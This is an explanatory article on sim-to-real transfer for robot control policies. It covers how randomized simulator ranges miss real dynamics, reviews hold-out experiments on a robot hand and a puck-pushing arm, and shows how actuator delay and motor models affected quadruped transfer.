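# Sim-to-real failures when real dynamics fall outside the randomized training range

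## What does a randomized simulator cover, and what lies outside it?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Roboticists call the controller a policy. It is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations, such as joint angles or camera images, into motor commands. The simulation uses a physics engine, a program that takes a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings and computes how everything moves in response to those commands, a few milliseconds at a time. Zero-shot transfer means running the policy on the real robot with no further training.

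No physics engine matches a real robot exactly. A common precaution is dynamics randomization, which means training on many simulated copies of the robot. The software draws each copy's masses, friction coefficients and other physical parameters at random from ranges the designer has chosen. Designers hope the real robot will behave like one of the copies, or close enough to one. Whether it does depends on what the ranges contain and on what the simulator's equations can represent.

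### Why train in simulation?

Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, works by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This takes a very large number of trials. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used about 100 million samples of experience to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Each command lasted 0.04 seconds, so a real arm would have needed about 46 days of continuous pushing to collect that many samples. Training in simulation took about eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

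Simulated experience has become easier to generate since then. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy at OpenAI for a five-fingered robot hand on 384 machines, which together generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. *CROSSBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) trained motion-tracking policies for several humanoid robots. For each robot, training used roughly 2.9 billion control steps, or about 1.8 years of continuous movement at 50 steps per second, and took under ten hours on one consumer graphics card.

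Besides being fast, simulation lets a legged robot learn to get up without being damaged by falls. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a simulation can also repeat the same slip a thousand times, restart from any saved state, and record contact forces that no sensor on the real robot measures.

Trial and error finds whatever behaviour scores well in the simulation, including behaviour that works only because the simulation is wrong. Peng and colleagues gave this as their reason for not training on a single set of physical parameters.

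### The objective

Write $\mu$ for the list of physical numbers that define one simulated robot and its surroundings, and $\rho$ for the probability distribution from which the software draws that list. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task, of limited length) the software draws a $\mu$, builds the corresponding robot, and lets the policy act. Peng and colleagues trained their policy $\pi$ to maximize

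$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the command, $r$ is the reward, and $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and commands in an episode. The inner expectation is the policy's average total reward when the physics has the setting $\mu$. The outer expectation averages this reward over all the settings that $\rho$ can produce.

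The real robot affects this formula only through the designer's choice of $\rho$. A setting with zero probability under $\rho$ has no weight in training. The policy may still work in such a setting, but the objective does not reward it for doing so.

Training also maximizes an average score over the randomized range, so it can favour a policy that fails in part of that range. If success earns 1 and failure 0, a policy that fails on the slipperiest 5% of simulated floors and succeeds on all the others scores 0.95. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten on every floor scores 0.90, so training favours the first. The trained policy can therefore fail on a real floor even when that floor's friction is well inside the range.

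The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi worked at the University of Sussex on evolutionary robotics, in which a program breeds controllers by mutation and selection. With Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, he found that controllers for a small wheeled robot transferred best when the simulator's noise was about as large as the real robot's. He later proposed randomly varying, from trial to trial, every feature of the simulation that the behaviour should not depend on, so that evolved controllers could not rely on it. Peng and colleagues discuss one of the more direct predecessors of their work, also from 2017, in which Rika Antonova and others randomized friction and latency (the time between a measurement or command and its effect) to teach a robot to pivot an object in its gripper. Peng and colleagues extended the approach to 95 randomized parameters and used a policy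 with memory, which can infer the dynamics it faces from past observations.

### Two different gaps

"Reality gap" is often used loosely for anything that goes wrong after transfer. In their survey of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real system, whatever policy is running. Its dynamics part is

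$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{M}_r}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The functions $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ give the probabilities of what happens after command $a$ in state $s$, in simulation and on the real system $\mathcal{M}_r$. $D$ measures the difference between these probabilities, and the expectation averages it over the states and commands that occur on the real system. A second term of the same form compares simulated and real sensor readings in the same state.

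The performance gap belongs to one particular policy. It is the absolute difference between the return that the policy earns in the simulation $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the return it earns on the real robot:

$$G_{\text{perf}}=\big|\,J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi)-J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\,\big|$$

The puck-pushing arm showed a small performance gap despite a sizable reality gap. When Peng and colleagues sent identical target motions to the simulated and real arms, the joints followed markedly different paths. Yet their memory policy succeeded in 91% of simulated episodes and 89% of 28 real ones, a difference of two percentage points that is well within the uncertainty of so few trials.

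Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that eliminating the reality gap is neither achievable nor necessary, and say the aim of transfer is to minimize the performance gap. Taken literally, that aim is met by a policy that fails every time in both simulation and reality, because its performance gap is zero. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the success rate on the real robot.

### What the ranges look like

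The randomized range is the set of parameter values that the simulator can draw during training. The table compares the choices Andrychowicz and colleagues made for a robot hand in 2018 with those Do and colleagues made for humanoids in 2026. A multiplication sign means the drawn number scales the simulator's default value.

| Quantity | Robot hand, 2018 | Humanoids, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | ×0.7 to ×1.3 | foot friction 0.3 to 1.2 |
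| Mass | object and links ×0.5 to ×1.5 | pelvis −3 to +3 kg |
| Joint damping | ×0.3 to ×3.0 | no entry |
| Actuator gains | ×0.75 to ×1.5 | ×0.8 to ×1.2 |
| Command delay | none or 80 ms, for each actuator | 0 to 20 ms |
| Geometry and balance | object dimensions ×0.95 to ×1.05 | pelvis centre of mass shifted by up to 2.5 cm along one axis and 5 cm along the other two |
| Gravity | each component shifted, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² | no entry |
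| Disturbances | random forces on the object | a push every 1 to 3 seconds |

Randomization ranges have no standard width. The highest friction in the hand's range is less than twice the lowest. The ratio is four for the humanoids' feet and fifty for Peng and colleagues' puck, whose friction coefficient ran from 0.1 to 5. Part of the difference comes from how well each team knew its machine. The OpenAI team had calibrated its simulated hand and centred many of the ranges on the results, whereas Peng and colleagues did little calibration and relied on wide ranges.

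Teams training similar robots in the same year also choose different ranges. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid, with static friction between 0.3 and 1.6 at the contacts and a command delay between 0 and 10 milliseconds. A humanoid with a 15-millisecond delay would fall outside this range but inside the one used by Do and colleagues.

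Some of the ranges have no fixed limits. The simulator draws the hand's gravity shifts from a normal distribution, so any value is possible in principle. But tilting the real hand by 12 degrees adds a sideways component of about 2 m/s², which is five standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution produces a value that extreme less than once in a million draws, so the tilt is effectively outside the training range, even though the table lists no boundary.

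### A value beyond the range

The simplest kind of mismatch is parametric, meaning that the simulator has the right equation but the real value lies outside the randomized range. Suppose a humanoid whose pelvis mass varied by 3 kg in training puts on a 5 kg rucksack. The simulator can represent the rucksack as extra mass at the pelvis, but training never sampled a value that large. In principle, the obvious remedy is to widen the range.

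Aljalbout and colleagues list wrong parameter values as a fundamental source of the dynamics gap, which they say persists because some properties are hard to measure precisely and some change over time. A designer may therefore have the correct equation and still not know what limits to set for the randomized range.

### A missing effect

The harder case is an effect for which the simulator has no equation. For example, a simulated joint might resist motion only through viscous damping, a torque proportional to speed, with a damping coefficient randomized between 0.05 and 0.5 N·m·s/rad. Under a steady torque of 0.2 N·m, the joint settles at the speed where damping balances the torque, which is the torque divided by the coefficient. Every simulated joint therefore turns, at speeds from 4 rad/s at the low end of the damping range to 0.4 rad/s at the high end.

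Now suppose the real joint has 0.3 N·m of static friction, which the motor must overcome before the joint moves. At 0.2 N·m of torque, the real joint stays still, but the simulated joint moves at a speed of 0.2 divided by the coefficient, which is greater than zero for any finite coefficient. Because the simulator lacks static friction, no setting of its parameters reproduces the real behaviour. This is called a structural mismatch.

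One might try to get close enough with a very large coefficient. At 20 N·m·s/rad the simulated joint creeps at 0.01 rad/s, which could pass for standing still. But the same coefficient then ruins the prediction at higher torques. Suppose that the real joint, once moving, has a constant friction of 0.3 N·m plus viscous damping of 0.1 N·m·s/rad:

| Applied torque | Speed of the real joint | Damping coefficient that would match it |
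|---|---|---|
| 0.2 N·m | 0 | none |
| 0.4 N·m | 1 rad/s | 0.4 N·m·s/rad |
| 0.6 N·m | 3 rad/s | 0.2 N·m·s/rad |

At 0.4 N·m the creeping simulated joint would turn at 0.02 rad/s, a fiftieth of the true speed. An engineer who tests the joint only at 0.4 and 0.6 N·m will compute the damping values in the last column, 0.4 and 0.2. Both are well inside the range, so the engineer will reasonably conclude that the simulator covers this joint. The failure appears only when the policy commands a small correction.

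The main alternative to randomization is system identification, which fits the simulator's parameters to recordings from the real robot, but it has the same limitation. A least-squares fit of the damping torque to the two moving cases gives a coefficient of 0.22, which predicts a speed of 0.9 rad/s at the torque where the real joint does not move. Aljalbout and colleagues note more generally that such fitting may be ineffective when the simulator's physical model makes fundamentally inaccurate assumptions.

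Whether a mismatch is parametric or structural depends on the simulator as much as on the robot. If the simulated joint lacks static friction, adding a term for it removes that structural mismatch. If the designer then randomizes the term between 0 and 0.2 N·m, a real joint with 0.3 N·m of static friction is a parametric mismatch. A range of 0 to 0.5 N·m would cover it. Strictly, every simulator has some structural mismatch, because none models all of physics. The outcome depends on whether the task relies on the missing physics.

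Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledged that their simulator left out some physical effects. Twenty motors drive the real hand through tendons, but the simulator applied torque directly to the joints. It also treated the fingers and objects as rigid bodies, although real contact surfaces deform. The team judged such effects "difficult or impossible" to model in a rigid-body simulator, but approximated others. Tendons produce backlash, slack that a motor must take up before the joint moves, so the team added a simple backlash model with two calibrated parameters per joint and randomized both. Randomization therefore covered backlash to the extent that the simple model is accurate. The team also fitted a static friction value for each joint, but the list of randomized parameters doesn't include it, so the simulator modeled static friction without varying it.

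To account for the remaining unmodeled effects, they applied random forces to the object. Once per episode, they drew the probability of a new force at each step from between 0.1% and 10%. Random forces train the policy to recover from knocks but are an imperfect substitute for missing physics. Their direction doesn't depend on the object's motion, whereas friction always opposes it.

The 2026 humanoid table has similar gaps. It has no row for static friction in the joints, backlash, motor temperature or battery voltage. Its "motor strength" row scales the two gains that convert position and speed errors into torque. That doesn't reproduce the effect of a sagging battery, which, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe it, lowers the maximum torque the motor can deliver. A robot with low gains can still reach full torque if the error grows large enough, which is impossible when the battery sags.

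Structural mismatch also occurs when the simulator contains something that reality lacks. *Physical AI* lists solver artifacts, which are by-products of the numerical method, among the things to check in any physics engine, along with parameter values and missing mechanisms. For example, simplified contact models can generate spurious forces inside a grasp. If those forces help hold the object, a policy can learn a grip that depends on them, and randomizing mass and friction will not necessarily remove the forces.

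### A wrong pattern in time

A real robot can also fall outside the training distribution while every parameter stays within its randomized range, if a parameter that training holds constant changes during use. Yi and colleagues drew friction when the simulation started and the command delay at each reset. In such a setup, a simulated robot may train on a grippy floor or a slippery one, but it never steps from the first onto the second. If spilled water lowers the friction on part of a real floor from 0.9 to 0.4, both values are within range, but training never included the drop between them.

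The simulator draws $\mu$ once and uses it at every step, so the policy trains only on constant sequences of values. A drifting sequence has probability zero even if $\rho$ covers each of its entries. Under the definitions above, this is a structural mismatch because no constant setting reproduces a change. It is easy to mistake for full coverage because the measured values all fall within the ranges in the table.

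Designers have good reason to hold parameters constant within an episode. The mass of a link does not change from one second to the next, and a policy with memory can infer constant values from its observations. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose a network with memory because the first moments of an episode can reveal how heavy the object is or how fast a finger can move, and the policy can then adjust. A policy trained only with constant physics may still revise such an estimate later, since the network receives new observations throughout the episode, but the training objective does not reward it for doing so.

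The opposite error is to redraw a value at every step when the real one persists. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many simulators add sensor noise as independent Gaussian values of fixed variance, although real sensor errors are often correlated in time and depend on the robot's state. Averaging a few readings removes most of the independent noise but none of a constant offset. The OpenAI team therefore used both kinds of error. For the object's position, they drew one error per episode with a standard deviation of 5 mm and another at every step with a standard deviation of 1 mm.

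If the designer anticipates a change in the dynamics during an episode, it is easy to add to the simulator. To imitate irregular latency, Peng and colleagues varied the duration of each command from step to step. Each command lasted 40 milliseconds plus a random extra, whose average was fixed for the episode at between 1 and 8 milliseconds. Friction could be redrawn during an episode in the same way, but the designer would still have to choose ranges for how fast and how often it changes.

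## What happens when a known effect is left out of training?

In a hold-out experiment, researchers leave a known effect out of training and run the resulting policy on the real robot, where the effect is still present. The policy then encounters physics that were absent from its training, much as it would if the designers had overlooked the effect. Researchers use a known effect because they cannot plan an experiment around one that nobody has thought of.

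### Five policies for one robot hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a hold-out experiment on OpenAI's five-fingered hand in 2018. The policy has to turn a block, which starts on the hand's palm, to a target orientation. Once the block is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the software sets a new target. The score is the number of targets reached in a row. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, fails to reach a target within 80 seconds, or reaches a score of 50.

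The team trained five policies. One had every randomization and added effect, one had none, and the other three each lacked one group of them. The "observation noise" group adds random errors to the positions the policy receives. The "physics randomizations" group varies physical parameters such as masses, friction and gravity, which otherwise stay at their default values.

The third group, "unmodeled effects", covers effects that the physics engine does not simulate by itself. The team used extra code to approximate backlash, delayed and noisy commands, and random forces on the block. They also imitated faults in the motion-capture system, which locates the fingertips by small lights attached to them. The real system sometimes loses track of a light, so in simulation a light's reported position occasionally froze for a second. It also froze whenever another finger or the block came close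 enough to hide the light. The name is misleading, because the team had foreseen all of these effects. Only the random forces were meant to cover whatever else the simulation might be missing.

The team then ran ten trials of each policy on the same real hand, interleaving them so that any change in the hand's condition would affect all five policies.

| Training condition | Median | Mean | Individual trials |
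|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 13 | 18.8 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| No physics randomizations | 2 | 3.5 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| No unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| None of these | 0 | 1.1 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The policy trained without the unmodeled effects still had a median of 2, even though its training randomized mass, friction, damping and actuator gains. Varying those parameters did not make up for the missing effects, as one would expect of a structural mismatch. Adding the effects was not enough either, since a policy trained with them but with fixed physical parameters also had a median of 2.

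Leaving out observation noise made less difference, which the team attributed to the very low noise of its motion-capture system. To check, they repeated the comparison using a camera-based estimate of the block's pose, whose position error on real images averaged about 9 mm. With this estimate, removing observation noise from training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

These failures did not show up in simulation. Policies learned faster in the simpler simulators. Learning to rotate the object took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) without randomization, and about 100 years (50 hours) to reach the same performance with everything randomized. Designers therefore have a practical reason to leave effects out. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, point out that starting with a few parameters, chosen from prior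 knowledge, shortens evaluation, but training will then leave out any effect missing from that knowledge.

### How much can ten trials show?

The full policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50, so its median of 13 is a rough figure. Matching each trial of one policy against each trial of another gives 100 pairs and avoids relying on medians. Counting a tie as half a win, the full policy wins 85 pairs against the policy without unmodeled effects and 81.5 against the one without physics randomizations. Both drops are significant at the 5% level under the Mann–Whitney rank test, which requires at least 77 wins.

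The full policy wins 53.5 pairs against the policy trained without observation noise, close to the half expected by chance, so the difference between their medians of 13 and 8.5 is weak evidence of any effect. In the camera-based comparison, the full policy wins 73.5 pairs, just short of the threshold.

Interleaving and significance tests account for chance in the trials, but all ten trials in each row of the table used the same trained network. Training also involves chance, so a second run under the same condition might produce a network that transfers better or worse. Andrychowicz and colleagues show one training run per condition and say they saw almost no instability in training. This suggests that simulated scores would be similar across runs, but networks with equal simulated scores can still behave differently on the real hand.

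The experiment also cannot show which effect within a group mattered. It removed backlash, delays, command noise, lost markers and random forces together, so any one of them could account for most of the drop.

The loss of 13 rotations also cannot be divided among the three groups. Removing each group separately lowers the result by 4.5, 11 and 11 rotations, a total of 26.5, but removing all three together lowers it by only 13. Either of the larger omissions is enough to ruin the policy, which leaves few rotations left to lose. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) tested object detectors trained on rendered images by adding randomized factors one at a time and by removing them one at a time from the best configuration. It treats the resulting differences as marginal contributions in the configurations tested and cautions against reading them as independent causal effects.

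More trials would help, but trials on real robots are expensive and hard to compare. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid manipulation, notes that experimenters cannot reset real trials to identical states, and that small changes in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can make a task much harder or easier. It uses the same set of starting layouts for every policy and runs 100 trials per task in each round of training.

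### Hold-outs on the puck-pushing arm

In 2017, Peng and colleagues had run more specific hold-out tests, most of which held one kind of parameter constant at a time. A trial counted as a success if the puck ended within 7 cm of its target. The counts below are calculated from the paper's success rates and numbers of trials.

| Training condition | Successes on the real arm | Rate |
|---|---|---|
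| Everything randomized | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Link masses fixed | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 | 48% |
| Command duration fixed | 5 of 17 | 29% |
| No observation noise | 3 of 12 | 25% |

Holding command duration, which represents latency in the simulator, constant hurt performance more than holding the mass of every link in the arm constant. The link mass result is the least certain, because the 25-point drop is only about twice its standard error.

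Peng and colleagues also trained a policy with no randomization, and it failed all ten real-world trials. It had no memory, so the fair comparison is with a memoryless policy trained with randomization, which succeeded in 8 of 12.

Observation noise mattered much more here than in the hand experiment, although both teams tracked the object with the same make of motion-capture system. One possible reason is that the arm's policy also received joint positions and velocities, which may have been noisier than the puck's position. Another is that training with noise makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs from any source, so the noise would help even if the real sensors were perfect.

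A hold-out experiment cannot separate these explanations. It shows that simulating an effect during training helps, but does not prove that the real robot suffers from that effect. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) contains a visual example. In one set of trials, randomizing the background during training raised success from 1 of 20 to 6 of 20 in the baseline real scene, and from 2 of 60 to 6 of 60 when the experimenters changed the object.

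### Effects nobody had included

Even with everything included in training, the OpenAI hand did much worse in reality than in simulation. Its median score was 50 across 100 simulated trials and 13 across ten trials on the robot. Since 50 was the maximum, at least half of the simulated trials reached it, but only one of the real trials did. For an octagonal prism, after further training on that shape, the medians were 30 in simulation and 5 on the robot.

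Andrychowicz and colleagues report that some failures had a visible cause, such as the object getting stuck when one of its edges caught in a screw hole in the hand. The simulated hand had no screw holes, so training never included this kind of jam. The random forces applied to the object in simulation could push it around but not hold it in place as a hole does.

The team also briefly tried a sphere and never managed more than a few rotations in a row. They offered two tentative explanations but did not settle on either. The first is that perhaps they should have randomized the parameters that govern rolling in MuJoCo, their physics engine, in which case the failure would be a parametric mismatch that suitable ranges might fix. The second is that rolling objects may be much more sensitive to unmodeled imperfections such as the screw holes, in which case the mismatch would be structural and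 fixing it would take a more detailed model of the hand.

Effects of this kind still surprise experienced teams. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues trained a two-wheeled robot to ride a slalom, jump a 1.2-metre gap from a ramp and land on a staircase. It succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. If the real success rate were also 99%, the chance of two or more failures in ten runs would be below 0.5%.

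During development, the robot sometimes took the ramp too slowly, and its rear wheel struck the front edge of the stairs. In simulation it could hit the edge and still complete the course, but on the real robot such impacts burst tyres and broke rims and carbon frames. The team spent several months adjusting the randomization and the course until the policy avoided this and two other failures that had not appeared in simulation.

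### Tracing a failure to its cause

A jammed block is easy to diagnose by looking, but a dropped block could have many causes. The symptom sometimes helps identify the cause. Muratore and colleagues note that simulators often underestimate friction, which can make commands too weak to get the robot moving, while errors in estimated parameters can quickly make the motion unstable.

Replaying commands gives more precise information. Engineers record the commands sent to the real robot, replay them in the simulator from the same starting position, and compare the two motions. The policy isn't involved in the replay, so any difference must come from the simulated dynamics or the measurements. To calibrate its simulator with replay, the OpenAI team moved each finger fully inward and outward, then back and forth repeatedly, and adjusted the simulator until its joint angles after one second of commands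 matched the recording as closely as possible.

A replay tests only the physics involved in the recorded motion. A simulator could match a recording of fingers moving without a block and still fail to reproduce the jam that occurs when they press a block against a screw hole. A mismatch in a replay also does not always cause a failure, as the puck-pushing arm showed.

To establish a cause, researchers have to change the suspected effect and see whether the failure changes too. They can do this in training, by removing the effect or adding it back, or on the robot itself. The OpenAI hand most often dropped the object while tilting its wrist down, so the team trained another policy with that wrist joint locked. The mean score in simulation barely changed, from 43.4 to 44.2, while the median on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5. This suggests that a good part of the gap involved the wrist,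 but it doesn't show what the simulator got wrong about it. The evidence is also weaker than that in the hold-out table, because the team tested the two policies at different times and made the locked-wrist policy by training an existing one further.

Covering the screw hole and rerunning the same policy would be a cleaner test. Adding the hole to the simulated hand should then reproduce the jam.

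Changing the physical setup can also rule out a suspected cause of failure. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction with the table and changed the contact in other ways. The fully randomized policy succeeded 91% of the time with the packet and 89% without it.

Many explanations in the literature are never tested. The bicycle robot's average lap on a flat indoor track took 6.85 seconds, compared with 6.1 in simulation. Jenelten and colleagues attribute the difference to inaccurate actuator dynamics and rolling resistance. Both are plausible, but the lap times alone don't show how much each contributed. Letting the robot coast with its drive motor off could measure the rolling resistance by itself.

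### Hold-out tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often remove randomizations one at a time but test the resulting policies in simulation. *VIRAL* (2025) did this for the visual randomizations used to train a humanoid, and found that removing all of them lowered success by 35%. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) found that success fell below 70% without randomized soil or obstacle properties. These tests show that a policy needs to train on the variation present in the test simulator, but they cannot detect an effect that is also missing from that simulator.

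*AffordSim* (2026) used a real robot, which had to pick up a banana and place it on a plate. Its best policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with full randomization, 4 without varied lighting, 3 without varied backgrounds and 1 without varied object positions. These factors all concern appearance and position, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of leaving dynamics out of training.

*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) is a closer successor to the 2018 experiment. Its robot plays a tabletop game in which magnets under the board drag a striker. Policies trained with an idealized motor controller and standard domain randomization failed immediately on the real machine because it could not carry out their commands. The team then recorded 12.5 minutes of real motion and trained a small neural network to predict how the motors respond. Policies trained with this network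 as the simulator's actuator model transferred even without randomization.

Ramachandran and colleagues also replayed identical commands on the robot and in the new simulation. The root-mean-square difference in velocity was 0.013 m/s, for commands of up to 0.7 m/s. The study thus combines a replay with a test of the suspected cause. But it describes the idealized version's failure only in words, so the improvement is hard to compare with the results in the hand's hold-out table. Between the two conditions, the team added the actuator model and also removed the randomization. The comparison shows that randomization was insufficient with the idealized motors and unnecessary with the learned model, but it does not show whether using both would have worked better.

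## How do delays and motor behaviour break a policy?

A policy's command passes through several stages of software and hardware before a joint receives any torque, and a simulator with ideal motors skips most of them. The tabletop robot that failed with an idealized motor controller is a recent example. Two studies of four-legged robots, from 2018 and 2019, explain the causes of this kind of failure in more detail.

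### From command to torque

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, used simulation to train a policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. A small computer on the robot runs the policy 50 times a second. It first needs a state estimate (an estimate of the robot's pose and velocity), and then takes time to evaluate the network. The real robot keeps moving during this delay, but a simple simulator pauses until the network's output is ready.

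That output gives a target angle for each of the 12 joints, which the computer sends to the motor controllers as network messages. Miller and colleagues measured the time between sending a command and receiving confirmation that it had taken effect, and set the simulated delay to 5 milliseconds. Messages can also get lost. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real robots commonly respond to a long interruption by slowing gradually to a safe stop, a response that simulators almost never include.

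A low-level controller then converts each target into a torque. The usual rule is proportional-derivative (PD) control, which acts like a spring and damper pulling the joint towards its target:

$$T = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}}-q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $T$ is the requested torque, $q$ the joint angle and $\dot q$ its velocity. With the gains that Miller and colleagues used, $k_p=60$ N·m/rad and $k_d=1.5$ N·m·s/rad, the controller requests 6 N·m for a stationary joint 0.1 radians from its target. Most simulators can reproduce this formula, but they leave out what manufacturers build around it, such as filters that suppress vibration and limits on how quickly a command may change. Much of this is in closed firmware.

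The motor driver turns the request into electric current by switching the supply voltage on and off. Aljalbout and colleagues put the driver's latency at hundreds of microseconds. Its finite resolution also creates a dead zone around zero, and its protection circuits cap the current. The motor converts the current into torque, and the gears multiply the torque while adding friction, inertia and slack. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the common shortcut of treating actuators as perfect torque sources. The simulated joint then receives the requested torque immediately, even if the real motor lacks the voltage, current or cooling to produce it.

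Most of the delay can come from outside the motor driver. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) measured a dead time of about 0.4 milliseconds in a single drive of Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped. When they fitted a simulator to recordings of the whole robot, a delay of 7.5 milliseconds matched best. The difference probably includes communication and filtering delays, although a fitted delay can also absorb lag from other effects that the simulator lacks.

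### Why delay destabilizes feedback

A delayed controller corrects the error the robot had a moment ago. If the robot moves slowly, the old error is close to the current one. In a fast oscillation, the joint may have reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction pushes it further in the direction it is already moving.

Engineers express this lag as a phase, where 360 degrees is one cycle of the oscillation. A delay of $\tau$ seconds produces a lag of $360 f\tau$ degrees at a frequency of $f$ cycles per second (Hz). At 5 Hz a cycle lasts 200 milliseconds, so a delay of 20 milliseconds is a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees.

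A feedback loop's phase margin is the extra phase lag it can tolerate before oscillations grow. Engineers measure it at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original strength. If that frequency is 5 Hz and the margin is 30 degrees, the loop becomes unstable when the extra delay exceeds 16.7 milliseconds. The table applies the same calculation to delays from real robots.

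| Delay | Source of the value | Lag at 1 Hz | Lag at 5 Hz | Lag at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ms | Tytan, one motor driver | 0.1° | 0.7° | 1.4° |
| 3 ms | Minitaur, low-level controller | 1.1° | 5.4° | 10.8° |
| 5 ms | Spot, commands to the motors | 1.8° | 9° | 18° |
| 7.5 ms | Tytan and ANYmal, complete robot | 2.7° | 13.5° | 27° |
| 15–19 ms | Minitaur, policy | 5.4–6.8° | 27–34° | 54–68° |

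At 5 Hz, the values in the last row fall on both sides of the 30-degree margin. This margin is only an example, because a neural network policy is nonlinear and has no single margin that applies to every movement. But the table shows why the same latency can be harmless in a slow walk and cause a gallop to fail.

The PD formula shows where the instability comes from. Suppose a joint oscillates about its target while the controller works from measurements that are $\tau$ seconds old. The delayed spring term no longer points exactly towards the target. Part of it acts in the direction of the velocity, feeding energy into the motion and cancelling some of the damping. With $\varphi=360f\tau$, the damping that remains is

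$$k_{\text{net}} = k_d\cos\varphi-\frac{k_p\sin\varphi}{2\pi f}$$

With Spot's gains and a 5 Hz oscillation, the damping falls from 1.5 N·m·s/rad without delay to 1.18 at 5 milliseconds and 0.09 at 20 milliseconds, a 94% loss. On the real Spot, the motor controllers evaluate the PD formula themselves, so this inner loop does not depend on the policy's timing. The full delay still affects the policy's own corrections.

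A policy trained without delay tends to learn strong, quick corrections, which score well in the simulator because they arrive on time but cause oscillation when there is delay. Varying other parameters is a poor substitute for training with delay. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) measured one leg actuator and found that damping mainly changed how strongly the motor responded at low frequencies, while inertia mainly changed how its response fell off at high ones. A command delay of 3 milliseconds instead showed up as a phase lag that depended on frequency. In the hold-out test on the puck-pushing arm, varying masses and friction likewise did not make up for keeping the command duration constant.

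### Minitaur: ideal motors and instant feedback

Minitaur, a quadruped made by Ghost Robotics, has eight motors that drive its legs without gears. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained it to trot and gallop in the Bullet physics engine.

The initial simulation used Bullet's built-in position control. At every time step, the engine solves for the torque that satisfies the control rule at the end of the step. A real controller cannot do this because it only has the current measurement. High gains that are stable in the simulator can therefore make the real motors oscillate. The policy trained with this motor model and no latency walked slowly in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately.

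The team then wrote an actuator model (the part of a simulator that turns a command into the torque a joint receives) based on an ideal direct-current motor, whose torque is proportional to its current. A controller that worked in simulation still often made the real Minitaur sink to its feet or fail to lift them. The team traced this to high currents, where the real motors' torque levels off while the ideal motor's keeps rising. They replaced the straight line relating current to torque with a curve made of several straight segments. With the finished model, a simulated motor closely followed the recorded motion of a real one.

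The original error was a structural mismatch, so tuning the ideal motor's torque constant could not fix it. A constant low enough to match the real motor at one high current would make the ideal motor too weak at low currents.

Tan and colleagues measured latency by sending a voltage spike lasting one time step and timing how long the sensors took to report the resulting movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the low-level controller, which ran on a microcontroller, and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the policy, which ran on a separate computer. They added both delays to the simulator by supplying observations that were late by the same amount.

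Training from scratch in the corrected simulator produced a gallop that reached about 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the real robot, a loss of 12%. A trot that the team had partly specified by hand was faster on the real robot than in simulation, at 0.60 m/s against 0.50 m/s. Both corrected policies therefore transferred, but these speeds don't isolate the effect of each correction.

For the trot, the team also compared three training conditions: the original simulator, the original simulator with random pushes, and the corrected simulator with random pushes. They trained 100 controllers under each condition, chose the three from each with the highest simulated scores, and ran each one three times on the robot. All of these did well in simulation. On the robot, both groups from the original simulator did poorly, while the third group scored about as well as it had in simulation.

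Training a policy to recover from strong pushes of 130 to 220 newtons every 1.2 seconds did not prepare it for delayed feedback and weak motors. Each push lasted only 0.06 seconds, whereas latency affects every correction the policy makes.

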